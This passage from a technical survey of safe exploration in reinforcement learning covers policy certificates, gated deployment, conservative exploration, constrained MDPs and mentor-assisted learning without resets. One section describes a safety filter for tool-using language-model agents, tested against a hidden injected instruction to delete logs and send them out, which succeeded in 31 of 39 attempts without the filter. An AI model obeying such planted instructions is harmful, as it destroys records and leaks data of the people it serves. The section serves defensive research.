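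*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) requires only that the value of every policy be approximately linear in the features, but it assumes that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Starting states and rewards can still be random. The algorithm freezes its policy in states it has explored well, so that the returns it recorded earlier remain valid. A Uniform-PAC version has on the order of $d^2H^6/\varepsilon^2$ bad episodes, for any $\varepsilon$ above a minimum set by the error of the linear approximation. The warehouse violates the assumption about actions because its short cut is only sometimes fatal. Steier lists Uniform-PAC guarantees for kernel methods and very large neural networks as an open problem, at least under conditions that can be checked from data.

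### Guarantees for the final policy

Some guarantees with "last-iterate" in their name cover only the policy at the end of training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies problems where the agent must also keep quantities such as safety or resource use within limits on average. A common method adjusts a penalty for breaking the limits during training, but this can make the policy swing between too cautious and too risky. The average over training may satisfy the limits even though the last policy doesn't.

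Tran and colleagues dampen these swings by penalising extreme policies and extreme Lagrange multipliers. In the version for a limited number of states, this reduces the number of episodes needed to find a final policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal and exceeds the limits by at most $\varepsilon$. The number falls from order $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to $\varepsilon^{-6}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a drop from $10^{14}$ to $10^6$, ignoring other factors. The guarantee suits a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a warehouse. It doesn't limit the number of unsafe training episodes, so it doesn't protect any real people involved in them.

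## Certificates issued before each episode

Regret and Uniform-PAC bounds limit only totals over many episodes, so a doctor supervising a learning algorithm can't use them to tell whether the policy for the next patient is good or is one of the mistakes that the theorems allow. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Certificates*, therefore require the algorithm to output a guarantee about its policy before each episode, so that a person can step in.

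A policy certificate has two parts. The return certificate is an interval $I_k$ that contains the policy's expected return in episode $k$. The optimality certificate is an upper bound $\varepsilon_k$ on the policy's optimality gap. In a medical setting, a doctor can choose the treatment herself if the interval's lower end is too low. In automated customer service, a company could charge less when $\varepsilon_k$ is high.

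### Certificates that are valid and also shrink

Valid certificates are easy to produce. If returns lie between 0 and $H$, an algorithm can announce the interval from 0 to $H$ and a gap of at most $H$ before every episode, and it will always be right. Dann and colleagues therefore define a guarantee with two conditions, which they call an IPOC bound ("individual policy certificates"). The first is validity. With probability at least $1-\delta$, in all episodes at once,

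$$V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \in I_k \quad\text{and}\quad V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \le \varepsilon_k.$$

The second condition limits the size of the certificates, and it comes in two forms. The cumulative form limits their sum, and the mistake form limits how many of them exceed any given level:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \varepsilon_k \le F(K) \ \text{ for every } K, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \#\{k : \varepsilon_k > \varepsilon\} \le F(\varepsilon) \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

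The interval $I_k$ must also be no wider than $\varepsilon_k$. The trivial certificates sum to $KH$, so they do not satisfy the cumulative form for any sublinear $F$. They also do not satisfy the mistake form, because they never shrink.

No gap exceeds its certificate, so the second condition also forces the agent to learn. A cumulative IPOC bound implies a regret bound of the same size, and a mistake IPOC bound implies Uniform-PAC. For the usual polynomial bounds, a mistake IPOC bound also implies a cumulative one. A cumulative bound does not imply a mistake bound, because it allows large certificates to keep occurring at a decreasing rate, just as a regret bound allows severe failures to.

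Certificates also identify the good policies. If at most 1,000 certificates can exceed 0.1, at least one of the first 1,001 is 0.1 or lower. In a problem where every episode starts in the same state, the user can save the policy with that certificate and stop learning at any time. A regret bound may imply that such a policy exists, but it doesn't show which one.

### Two estimates side by side

UCBVI already calculates half of a certificate, since its optimistic value is an upper limit on the best achievable return. ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates"), the algorithm of Dann and colleagues for finite MDPs, adds a pessimistic value for the policy it is about to use. It works backwards from the last step with the estimated rewards $\hat r_k$ and transition probabilities $\hat P_k$, adding a margin $\psi$ to one estimate and subtracting it from the other:

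$$\overline Q_{k,h}(s,a) = \min\Big\{H-h+1,\; \hat r_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_k(s' \mid s,a)\,\overline V_{k,h+1}(s') + \psi_{k,h}(s,a)\Big\},$$

$$\underline Q_{k,h}(s,a) = \max\Big\{0,\; \hat r_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_k(s' \mid s,a)\,\underline V_{k,h+1}(s') - \psi_{k,h}(s,a)\Big\}.$$

The policy takes the action with the highest $\overline Q$, as in UCBVI. Both $\overline V$ and $\underline V$ are the estimates for that action. With high probability, at every state and step,

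$$\underline V_{k,h} \;\le\; V_h^{\pi_k} \;\le\; V_h^* \;\le\; \overline V_{k,h}.$$

The return certificate is the interval from $\underline V_{k,1}$ to $\overline V_{k,1}$ at the starting state, and the optimality certificate is its width.

The lower estimate also improves exploration. UCBVI's variance-based bonus needed a separate regret argument to cover the distance between its optimistic values and $V^*$. In ORLC this distance is at most $\overline V - \underline V$, which the algorithm has just calculated, so it goes directly into the margin:

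$$\psi_{k,h} = \big(1 + \sqrt{12}\,\sigma_{k,h}\big)\phi(n) + 45SH^2\phi(n)^2 + \frac1H \sum_{s'} \hat P_k(s' \mid s,a)\big(\overline V_{k,h+1}(s') - \underline V_{k,h+1}(s')\big).$$

Here $\sigma_{k,h}$ is the estimated standard deviation of the next state's optimistic value, and $\phi(n)$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tries. Like UBEV's bonus, $\phi$ contains a double logarithm of $n$ but no logarithm of time.

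The lower bound is harder to justify because the policy depends on the same data as the estimated probabilities. To avoid the usual factor of $\sqrt S$, Dann and colleagues bound the error in averaging the fixed function $V^*$ and subtract an allowance for the difference between $V^*$ and the policy's value. That difference is again at most $\overline V - \underline V$. Their certificates are tighter because the policy is known to be approaching the optimal one.

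### The bound

The number of episodes in which ORLC announces a certificate above $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon},$$

apart from logarithms. This is a mistake IPOC bound, so it is also a Uniform-PAC bound, and adding it up over all severities gives a regret of order $H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^3$. The first term of the mistake bound matches the lower bound and is the larger one when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(SH)$. The regret is of the best possible order once $K$ reaches about $S^3AH^4$. Unlike UCBVI's regret bound, it needs no condition that $SA$ be at least $H$.

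For 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula allows about 100,000 certificates larger than half the maximum return and 5.5 million larger than 1 percent of it. UBEV's bound allows 200,000 gaps above the first threshold and 500 million above the second, though it also covers transitions that vary by step.

As before, the constants are much larger. With $\delta = 0.05$, the term $45SH^2\phi(n)^2$ alone exceeds 10 until the agent has taken an action about 39,000 times. Before that point, an episode that begins with that action gets the trivial interval from 0 to 10. A second version of ORLC has the same guarantee but uses the smallest of several valid margins, and its margin for the lower estimate drops below 10 after at most about 270 tries.

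In simulations on random MDPs with 20 states and 4 actions, this second version approached the best policy much sooner than UBEV or UCBVI with the variance-based bonus. Its lead was larger with 50-step episodes than with 10-step episodes.

### A change in the people who arrive

Patients and customers differ, so Dann and colleagues also study episodes that begin with a context, such as a patient's background. The context is a list of numbers, and the rewards and transition probabilities depend on it linearly. Their algorithm, ORLC-SI, uses regressions instead of counts, so it can apply what it learns from one patient to another.

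The test of ORLC-SI used a simulated MDP with 10 states, 40 actions and episodes of 5 steps. Ten context features affected the rewards. Four of them were rare for the first two million episodes and as common as the others for the next two million. A call centre might see a similar change when a regional outage brings in unusual callers. Both the policy's optimality gap and the certificates jumped after the change. Over the run, the correlation between certificate and true gap was 0.94.

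The high correlation is encouraging, particularly because the theorem for ORLC-SI guarantees very little here. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it limits the sum of the certificates to about 110 million, while four million trivial certificates would add up to only 20 million. But a certificate can be highly correlated with the true gap and still be far too large, which matters to someone deciding when to intervene. In a second test, on a contextual bandit, the correlation was 0.88, but the true gap was above 0.2 in just over 42 percent of the episodes with a certificate above 0.2, so most interventions at that threshold would have been unnecessary.

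The algorithm observed the contexts, so it could detect that the new callers were unfamiliar. A simple measure of familiarity might have given the same warning, but it would miss drops in performance caused by exploration. In a bandit with 100 arms and no contexts, ORLC's certificates also rose in the episodes when the algorithm tried a poor arm.

ORLC-SI has only a cumulative IPOC bound, and Dann and colleagues prove that it can't have a mistake bound. Suppose two kinds of patient alternate, and there are two treatments, each best for a different kind. Every time the algorithm gives the first kind its best treatment, the bonus for giving that treatment to the second kind can grow slightly. The algorithm therefore keeps retrying the wrong treatment, as it would with a bonus that grows with the logarithm of time, and issues infinitely many large certificates.

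### A gate on the certified return

Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate is below the desired tolerance, and collecting more data if the certificate stays large. But the agent collects its data by running the policies that this rule would block.

In the two-world example with one choice per episode, the safe action returns 0.5 and the untested one returns either 1 or 0 (death). A supervisor lets the agent run its policy only if the certified return is at least 0.4, and otherwise orders the safe action. The table shows ORLC's intervals with the tighter margins and $\delta = 0.05$, after 1,000 tries of the safe action.

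| Action | Tries | Certified return | Gate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 0.43 to 0.57 | Open |
| Untested | 0 | 0 to 1 | Closed |

ORLC proposes the untested action because its upper bound of 1 is higher than the safe action's 0.57, and the supervisor refuses. The next episode adds one more try of the safe action, which slightly narrows the safe action's interval and leaves the other unchanged, so ORLC makes the same proposal forever and is always refused. Any threshold above zero has this effect. In the good world, the loss is 0.5 in every episode, the same as for an agent that never tries the untested action. ORLC's bound on the number of large certificates no longer applies, because its proof assumes that the agent runs the policies it proposes.

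Without the gate, ORLC could try the deadly action up to 20 times. Before each of those episodes, its certificate would correctly warn that the return could be as low as 0. But ORLC would issue the same certificate in the good world before trying the action for the first time.

The certificates do at least bound how much return the supervisor gives up by choosing the safe action. The best achievable return may be as high as 1, and the safe action is certain to return at least 0.43, so the supervisor may be giving up as much as 0.57 per episode. More data on the safe action can't bring this bound below 0.5.

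Data from elsewhere can raise an untested action's certified minimum enough to pass the gate. If others have tried the action 14 times and always received a return of 1, its certified minimum rises to 0.41, though they took the risk of trying it.

Another approach uses the randomness of a policy already known to be safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much more often a new policy may take an action than the safe policy does. The limit is set from the safe policy's past losses to keep the expected loss within a tolerance the user chooses. For example, if the safe policy takes a doubtful action once in a thousand cases, a limit of ten lets the new policy take it at most once in a hundred. An action that the safe policy never takes stays forbidden, because the limit only multiplies the safe policy's own probability of taking it.

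In longer episodes, a gate can let through a policy that ends with an untested action. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy takes the long route for nine steps and an untested action on the tenth. If the long route is well known, the policy has a certified return of almost 5.4 whatever happens on the last step. A gate set at 5 would let the policy run, even if the untested action turned out to be fatal.

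### Returns and disasters

The gate fails here because certificates concern expected return, so even a perfect certificate can fail to reflect frequent disasters. It would show a gap of zero for the best warehouse policy, although that policy ends 41 percent of its episodes in the stairwell.

If the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the lower end of the interval bounds the risk of death. But ORLC's margins are poorly suited to small risks. To certify a risk below 1 percent for one of two actions, it needs about 59,000 tries without a death, while a statistical test designed for rare events needs about 300.

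A user who cares about both reward and survival could calculate a second lower estimate for the same policy, with survival as the reward. ORLC's tighter margins would not apply to this second estimate, because they rely on the policy approaching the best one for the reward being estimated. The second estimate's margins would therefore include the factor of $\sqrt S$.

Dann and colleagues name certificates for conditional value at risk as future work. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) bounds the whole distribution of a new policy's return, including its conditional value at risk, using only episodes from older policies. The method gives more weight to logged episodes that the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce. If the old policy tossed a coin between two actions at each of 10 steps and the new one always takes the first,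 on average only one logged episode in 1,024 matches the new policy, and it gets a weight of 1,024. The variance of the estimates can therefore grow exponentially with episode length. The method also requires the older policies to have had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. ORLC's logs don't meet this requirement, because ORLC always takes the action with the highest estimate.

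Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a policy's average performance on a new task from the outcome of a single run. They consider guarantees for a single run more appropriate in medicine, where one failure may be unacceptable, but these need far more data. With 250 sample tasks and 1,000 runs on each, all 250,000 runs can be used for a guarantee about average performance, but only one run per task can be used for a guarantee about a single run, because runs on the same task aren't independent. Even if all 250 of those runs succeed, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the risk of failure is about 1.2 percent. Both kinds of guarantee assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the samples.

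ORLC also assumes that the risks stay the same over time. Suppose the short cut has caused a fall in 10 percent of a million tries, and then someone waxes the floor and the risk rises to 50 percent. After 10,000 more tries, the pooled estimate is still only 10.4 percent. The interval stays narrow but no longer contains the true risk, because the state and context don't record the change to the floor.

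### Neural networks and language models

ORLC counts visits to states, so it can't handle policies that are large neural networks. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) periodically calculates a certificate while training such networks for simulated control tasks. The certificate bounds the expected return averaged over a distribution of similar policies. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) obtains a bound after training by freezing the network and running it for a few episodes, which is too late for anyone affected by the training or those episodes.

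One can also ask a language model how likely it is to succeed, which may give a useful forecast but not a guarantee. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. In one experiment, the models could accept or decline paid tasks, with a penalty for failure equal to the reward for success. Their decisions were approximately rational given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to give better forecasts at each step.

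### Blocking actions instead of announcing risk

A policy certificate leaves the decision to a person, while some later methods block actions automatically. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that an action will cause harm. If the set includes the true theory, the highest of these probabilities is a safe upper limit on the true probability of harm. In the two-world example, the theory that the untested action is deadly gives it a harm probability of 1, so a rule that uses this limit blocks the action in both worlds.

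Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, certify the probability of irreversible harm when a language model acts through software tools, for example by deleting files or sending payments. An engineer describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write, and lists the possible outcomes of each action. Logs of earlier episodes then limit how likely each outcome can be. Let $U_j(s)$ be the highest probability of harm within $j$ more steps, with $U_j = 1$ once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has stopped. Then

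$$U_j(s) = \max_{a \text{ permitted in } s}\; \max_{q \in C(s,a)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\,U_{j-1}(s'),$$

where $C(s,a)$ contains every distribution over the listed outcomes that is compatible with the logs. The filter forbids actions until $U$ at the start is within a chosen budget. Because the formula assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action, the certificate stays valid when another model replaces the first.

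For an untried action, $C(s,a)$ contains every distribution over the listed outcomes, so the calculation assumes the worst distribution. In a simulated file system, the logs came from a competent agent that never took a dangerous action. A method that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified a risk of zero and blocked nothing, and an adversary then caused harm in every trial. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked 4.2 percent of state-action pairs and prevented all harm. A rule that blocked every pair with fewer than ten tries was equally safe but blocked 80 percent.

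They then put seven agents behind the filter, six of them small language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The seven agents caused no harm in 1,050 episodes combined. In about a quarter of these, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete logs and send them out. Without the filter, this attack succeeded against the largest model in 31 of 39 attempts. That model completed as many of its legitimate tasks with the filter as without it.

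The filter is less restrictive than the gate in the two-world example because the engineer's list rules out harm for most untried actions. If the list leaves out a possible outcome, the guarantee fails. The yes-or-no facts must also include everything that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei test this on the logs, and the test detected the problem when they removed the fact recording whether the agent had obtained confirmation. But the test covers only actions that appear often enough in the logs, so it can't check untried ones.

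## What must be assumed when mistakes are permanent

Baheri and Wei's filter relies on an engineer to list in advance what each action can lead to. Without resets, every guarantee needs some assumption or outside help of this kind, since an agent in the two-world example can learn about the untested action only by taking it. In Plaut and colleagues' taxonomy, theorists can assume that every error is recoverable, that the agent knows enough beforehand to avoid fatal errors, or that it can ask someone for help.

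Resets and a finite diameter both make errors recoverable. An agent that knows in advance exactly which actions are fatal can avoid them and explore the rest freely. More often, the agent knows in advance only that one particular policy is safe.

### Staying close to a safe policy

A hospital or company usually has such a policy, namely whatever it does now. In conservative exploration, the agent must never do much worse than this baseline while it learns. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea from bandits to MDPs. In episodic problems, they require that after every episode $k$,

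$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_1^{\pi_j}(s_1) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,V_1^{b}(s_1),$$

where $V_1^b$ is the value of the baseline and $\alpha$ is the share of it that the user is willing to lose.

This condition limits only the running total. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the agent can follow the baseline until it has accumulated enough return to run UCBVI for a whole episode. If $\alpha$ is 1 percent and the baseline always survives, the agent can follow 99 safe episodes with one in which death is certain and still meet the condition.

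Garcelon and colleagues also study a single continuous run. There, a risky action may take the agent to a state where even the baseline earns little, so going back to the baseline may not rebuild the reserve. They therefore assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that every policy keeps visiting every state. This rules out traps, so the baseline protects the agent only from temporary losses. The assumption is stricter than a finite diameter. Even the warehouse with a ladder doesn't satisfy it, because a robot that always takes the long route never visits the stairwell.

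*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the resets but requires every episode to have an expected return of at least $\gamma$. The user supplies the baseline policy and $\gamma$, which must be lower than the baseline's value by some margin $\kappa > 0$. Before each episode, the paper's algorithm, StepMix, calculates an optimistic policy. It then finds the smallest $h$ for which following the baseline for the first $h$ steps and the optimistic policy after that has a pessimistic return estimate of at least $\gamma$. At step $h$ it chooses at random between the baseline and the optimistic policy, with the odds set so that the pessimistic estimate equals $\gamma$. If even the baseline's pessimistic estimate is below $\gamma$, it follows the baseline throughout.

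With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode meets the minimum, and the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A + H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta_0$ is the baseline's optimality gap. The first term is the best possible without any minimum, so for large $K$ caution costs almost nothing. But the last term can be large. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, $\Delta_0 = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, it is 10 million, whereas following the baseline for a million episodes would lose only one million. Li and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that some extra cost is unavoidable, about 450,000 for these numbers before constants. If the user has only records of the baseline in use, StepMix can learn a baseline from them, but the theorem then asks for roughly two billion recorded episodes.

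A minimum expected return permits deaths, as a gate on certified returns does. Suppose the safe action in the two-world example earns 0.5 at each of 10 steps, and the agent already has an accurate estimate of this reward. If the minimum is 4.9, StepMix takes the safe action for nine steps and the untested one on the tenth with probability 0.2. Its pessimistic estimate of the return is $4.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 4.9$, which meets the minimum. In the deadly world, each such episode has a 20 percent chance of killing the agent, even though no episode violates the constraint.

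### Limits on expected cost

Constrained MDPs separate safety from reward. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay below a limit. For an agent that knows a policy with expected cost at least $\kappa$ below the limit, Li and colleagues report that an algorithm called DOPE has regret of order

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{H^6S^2AK}$$

and, with high probability, never uses a policy that exceeds the limit. Without a known safe policy, the agent has to find one by trial, and guarantees such as that of Zuo and colleagues bound the total violation instead of excluding it.

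Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, explain why zero violations are possible. The damage in a single step is bounded, and the safe policy stays below the limit by a known amount, so the agent can explore aggressively with some known probability. Suppose a death has a cost of 1, the limit is a 1 percent risk per episode and the safe policy has a risk of 0.5 percent. The agent can then run any policy, even one that is always fatal, in about one episode out of 200. A million episodes with "zero violations" may therefore include 10,000 deaths, because only exceeding the 1 percent limit counts as a violation.

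A limit of zero deaths leaves no slack, because no policy has a negative risk. The bound is then infinite. Small slack also weakens the bound. With $\kappa = 0.005$ and the same 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, DOPE's bound falls below the trivial bound $KH$ only after about 200 billion episodes. These results also rely on resets. If the first death ended the run, an agent with a 1 percent risk per episode would last 100 episodes on average. Plaut and colleagues (2024) note that the two closest results on constrained MDPs assume a strictly safe policy known from the start, periodic resets and observable costs.

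### An adviser who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) does not assume resets or a trap-free environment. The agent has one continuous life with discounted rewards. At each step it either acts itself or delegates to an adviser and observes what the adviser does.

In every state, the adviser must avoid actions that lower the best achievable long-run reward and must take an optimal action with probability above some $\varepsilon$. It may otherwise perform badly. In a bandit, no action leads to a trap, so an adviser who chooses at random meets both conditions.

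The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It draws one according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps, and draws again. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would never take that action in the current state under at least one of the other hypotheses. If so, it delegates to the adviser. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

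In the two-world example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the adviser takes the untested action more than 10 percent of the time in the good world and never in the deadly one. If the adviser takes it even once, the agent can conclude that the action is safe. If the adviser hasn't taken it in 44 delegations, the probability of the good world has fallen from one half to below 1 percent, and the agent can rule that world out. The agent never dies, and in the good world it has less than a 1 percent chance of missing the better action.

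With a discount factor $\gamma$, rewards matter for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Kosoy proves a regret bound of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and shows that, with high probability, the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of 100 million steps, ignoring all other factors, this gives a regret bound of a million and a hundred delegations. One of the ignored factors is the number of hypotheses $N$, and the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$. With a thousand hypotheses, two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is informative only for horizons beyond $10^{19}$ steps. The theorem also requires finitely many states.

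### Asking in unfamiliar states

Outside a simulation, an agent may never see exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore describe each state by $n$ numbers and let the agent ask a mentor what to do in its current state. The agent gets the answer before it acts. It learns only from these answers and doesn't use its own rewards.

They measure regret against the mentor's whole life, starting from the same state. If $s_t^m$ is the mentor's state at step $t$ and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy, then

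$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

An agent that enters hell while the mentor enters heaven has a regret of $T-1$. Regret now includes the reward the agent loses by being in a worse state than the mentor, even if it acts as well as possible from there.

In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any algorithm that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They therefore also assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class has a finite VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible pattern of actions. For the class of policies that take the short cut whenever the floor is drier than some threshold, $d$ is 1. The next state must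 also be somewhat unpredictable, unless the class meets a stricter condition.

The other main assumption, local generalization, is that knowledge carries over between similar states. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Using the mentor's answer from $s'$ in state $s$ thus adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, size alone would be a poor description of the state. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure the distances between states.

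The proof builds the agent in three stages. Take $n = 1$, $L = 1$ and $T = 10^8$ steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

1. **Learning from few answers.** Known algorithms that see the mentor's action after every step make only about $d\log T$ wrong predictions. Plaut and colleagues run one on a random sample of $k$ steps. Since the sample is representative, the number of errors over the whole run is at most about $T/k$ times as large as in the sample. With $k = 10^6$, this is about 100 errors.
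2. **Asking when the state is unfamiliar.** The algorithm from the first stage proposes an action. The agent takes it only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$, and otherwise asks and does as the mentor advises. An error now adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, 100 errors add a total risk of 0.01.
3. **From safety to reward.** The same agent, unchanged, also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The proof takes the risk in the second stage to be the risk of moving to worse states than the mentor would.

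For the third stage, Plaut and colleagues add and subtract the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{state-based}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{action-based}}.$$

The action-based part is the reward that the agent loses immediately by acting differently from the mentor, which is at most 100 for 100 errors. The state-based part is the loss from being in worse states. If the errors shift the transition probabilities by 0.01 in total, the agent's chance of being in a trap at any step is at most 0.01 higher than the mentor's. Rewards are at most 1, so the agent loses at most 0.01 per step this way, or a million over the run. A fatal error can lose all future reward, so the total risk, and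 not just the average risk per step, has to shrink as $T$ grows.

For general $n$, both the regret and the expected number of questions are of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from logarithms and factors such as $L$ and $d$. Both grow more slowly than $T$, so the average loss and the rate of asking tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states without resets or recoverable errors.

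### What the mentor has to provide

The exponent approaches 1 quickly as states need more numbers to describe them, because the mentor's answers have to cover an $n$-dimensional space.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question, $T = 10^8$ | Steps until the share is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 5% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 22% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 43% | $10^{44}$ |

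The same percentages apply to the regret per step. An initial set of recorded answers might reduce both, but the theorem doesn't cover this. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that measuring distances perfectly amounts to perfectly detecting unfamiliar situations, which nobody can do. A policy certificate with a low minimum could also trigger a request, but it covers a whole episode, not just the next action.

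The mentor must be available throughout and answer before the agent has to act. That is realistic for a surgeon standing beside a surgical robot, but less so for one person supervising thousands of agents.

Regret is also measured against the mentor's performance, so an agent that follows the mentor into a trap has no regret. If the mentor in the good world always takes the safe action, the agent does too, and it forgoes half the reward forever, again without regret. Kosoy's agent can do better than its adviser, but only because the adviser sometimes takes the better action and the agent has a finite list of hypotheses to test.

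### Abstaining when nobody can help

Plaut and colleagues suggest learning without a mentor as future work, and Liaw and Plaut study it in a paper for a 2026 conference. In each round, their agent sees an input described by $n$ numbers and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. That policy earns at most 1 per round, but its losses can be arbitrarily large. They place a typical input at the origin and assume that the policy does well there and that its average reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.

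If every input is at distance $T$ from the origin, the two-world dilemma arises again, because the policy might earn 1 on all of them or $1 - LT$ on all of them. Trying the policy once in the second case adds about as much regret as never trying it in the first, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

When inputs come from a fixed distribution, the agent can learn near the origin. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains at distances beyond about $\ln T$. It divides the region inside into small cubes and follows the policy in each one until the evidence shows that the policy does harm there. A mistake can then cost at most about $L\ln T$. The regret is of order

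$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term covers the inputs on which the agent abstains without learning anything. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most $T$. With $n = 1$ and $L + \sigma^2 = 1$, the first term drops below that only after about 24 million rounds, before constants.

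These losses are not permanent in the way a trap is. Liaw and Plaut note that any single loss becomes tolerable if the run is long enough, and they suggest traps as a model of errors that no later reward can make up for.

### Counting resets

An operator can undo some mistakes that a robot cannot, for example by carrying it out of a stairwell. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai treats the reset as an action the agent can choose, which earns no reward and returns the agent to the starting state, and counts the number of resets as a second kind of regret. UCBVI uses a reset in every episode, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In the two-world example, an agent that resets only when stuck needs at most one reset.

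Dai's algorithm, Reset-UCRL, is UCRL2 with exact knowledge of what the reset does. In a simulation it earned more reward with fewer resets than both UCRL2 and an improved variant of it, and it stopped resetting once it was in the best part of the environment. Dai doesn't prove a bound for Reset-UCRL.

The proposal assumes that resets don't raise the best long-run reward, so the ideal policy needs none. The warehouse violates this assumption. A robot that takes the short cut until it falls earns 10 on average before each reset, or about 0.91 per step including the reset, compared with 0.6 on the long route. It therefore earns the most by repeatedly falling down the stairs and calling the operator for a reset. When reward and resets conflict in this way, Dai looks for policies that can't improve on one without doing worse on the other. If the operator instead subtracts a penalty from the reward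 for each reset, the long route becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 3.4, or almost six steps of reward on that route.

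## Delayed outcomes and episodes that affect one another

An operator who carries a robot out of a stairwell provides a real reset. Many other proposed uses of reinforcement learning have only a stream of cases, such as deliveries, customers or patients, and the next case has to take the place of the reset. UCBVI's bound applies to such a stream, and measures the whole loss, under four conditions:

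1. The same action in the same state has the same probabilities and rewards in every episode.
2. The agent observes the starting state, and its actions in earlier episodes have changed neither that state nor anything else that affects the new episode.
3. The agent learns how each episode went before it chooses the next policy.
4. Everything lost through an episode is lost within its $H$ steps.

If earlier actions have changed only the observed starting state, the theorem still holds, but its regret leaves out the damage.

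*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) lets the length of an episode vary at random, like the length of a visit to a website. It adapts UCBVI by weighting the reward at each step by the probability that the episode lasts that long. If every step has a 10 percent chance of being the last, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which is ordinary discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$. The regret is still of order $\sqrt{SAK}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$. The length must not depend on the agent's actions, so the theorem doesn't cover visitors who leave because the agent annoyed them, unless the model treats leaving as a trap.

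### Thirty thousand episodes before the first outcome

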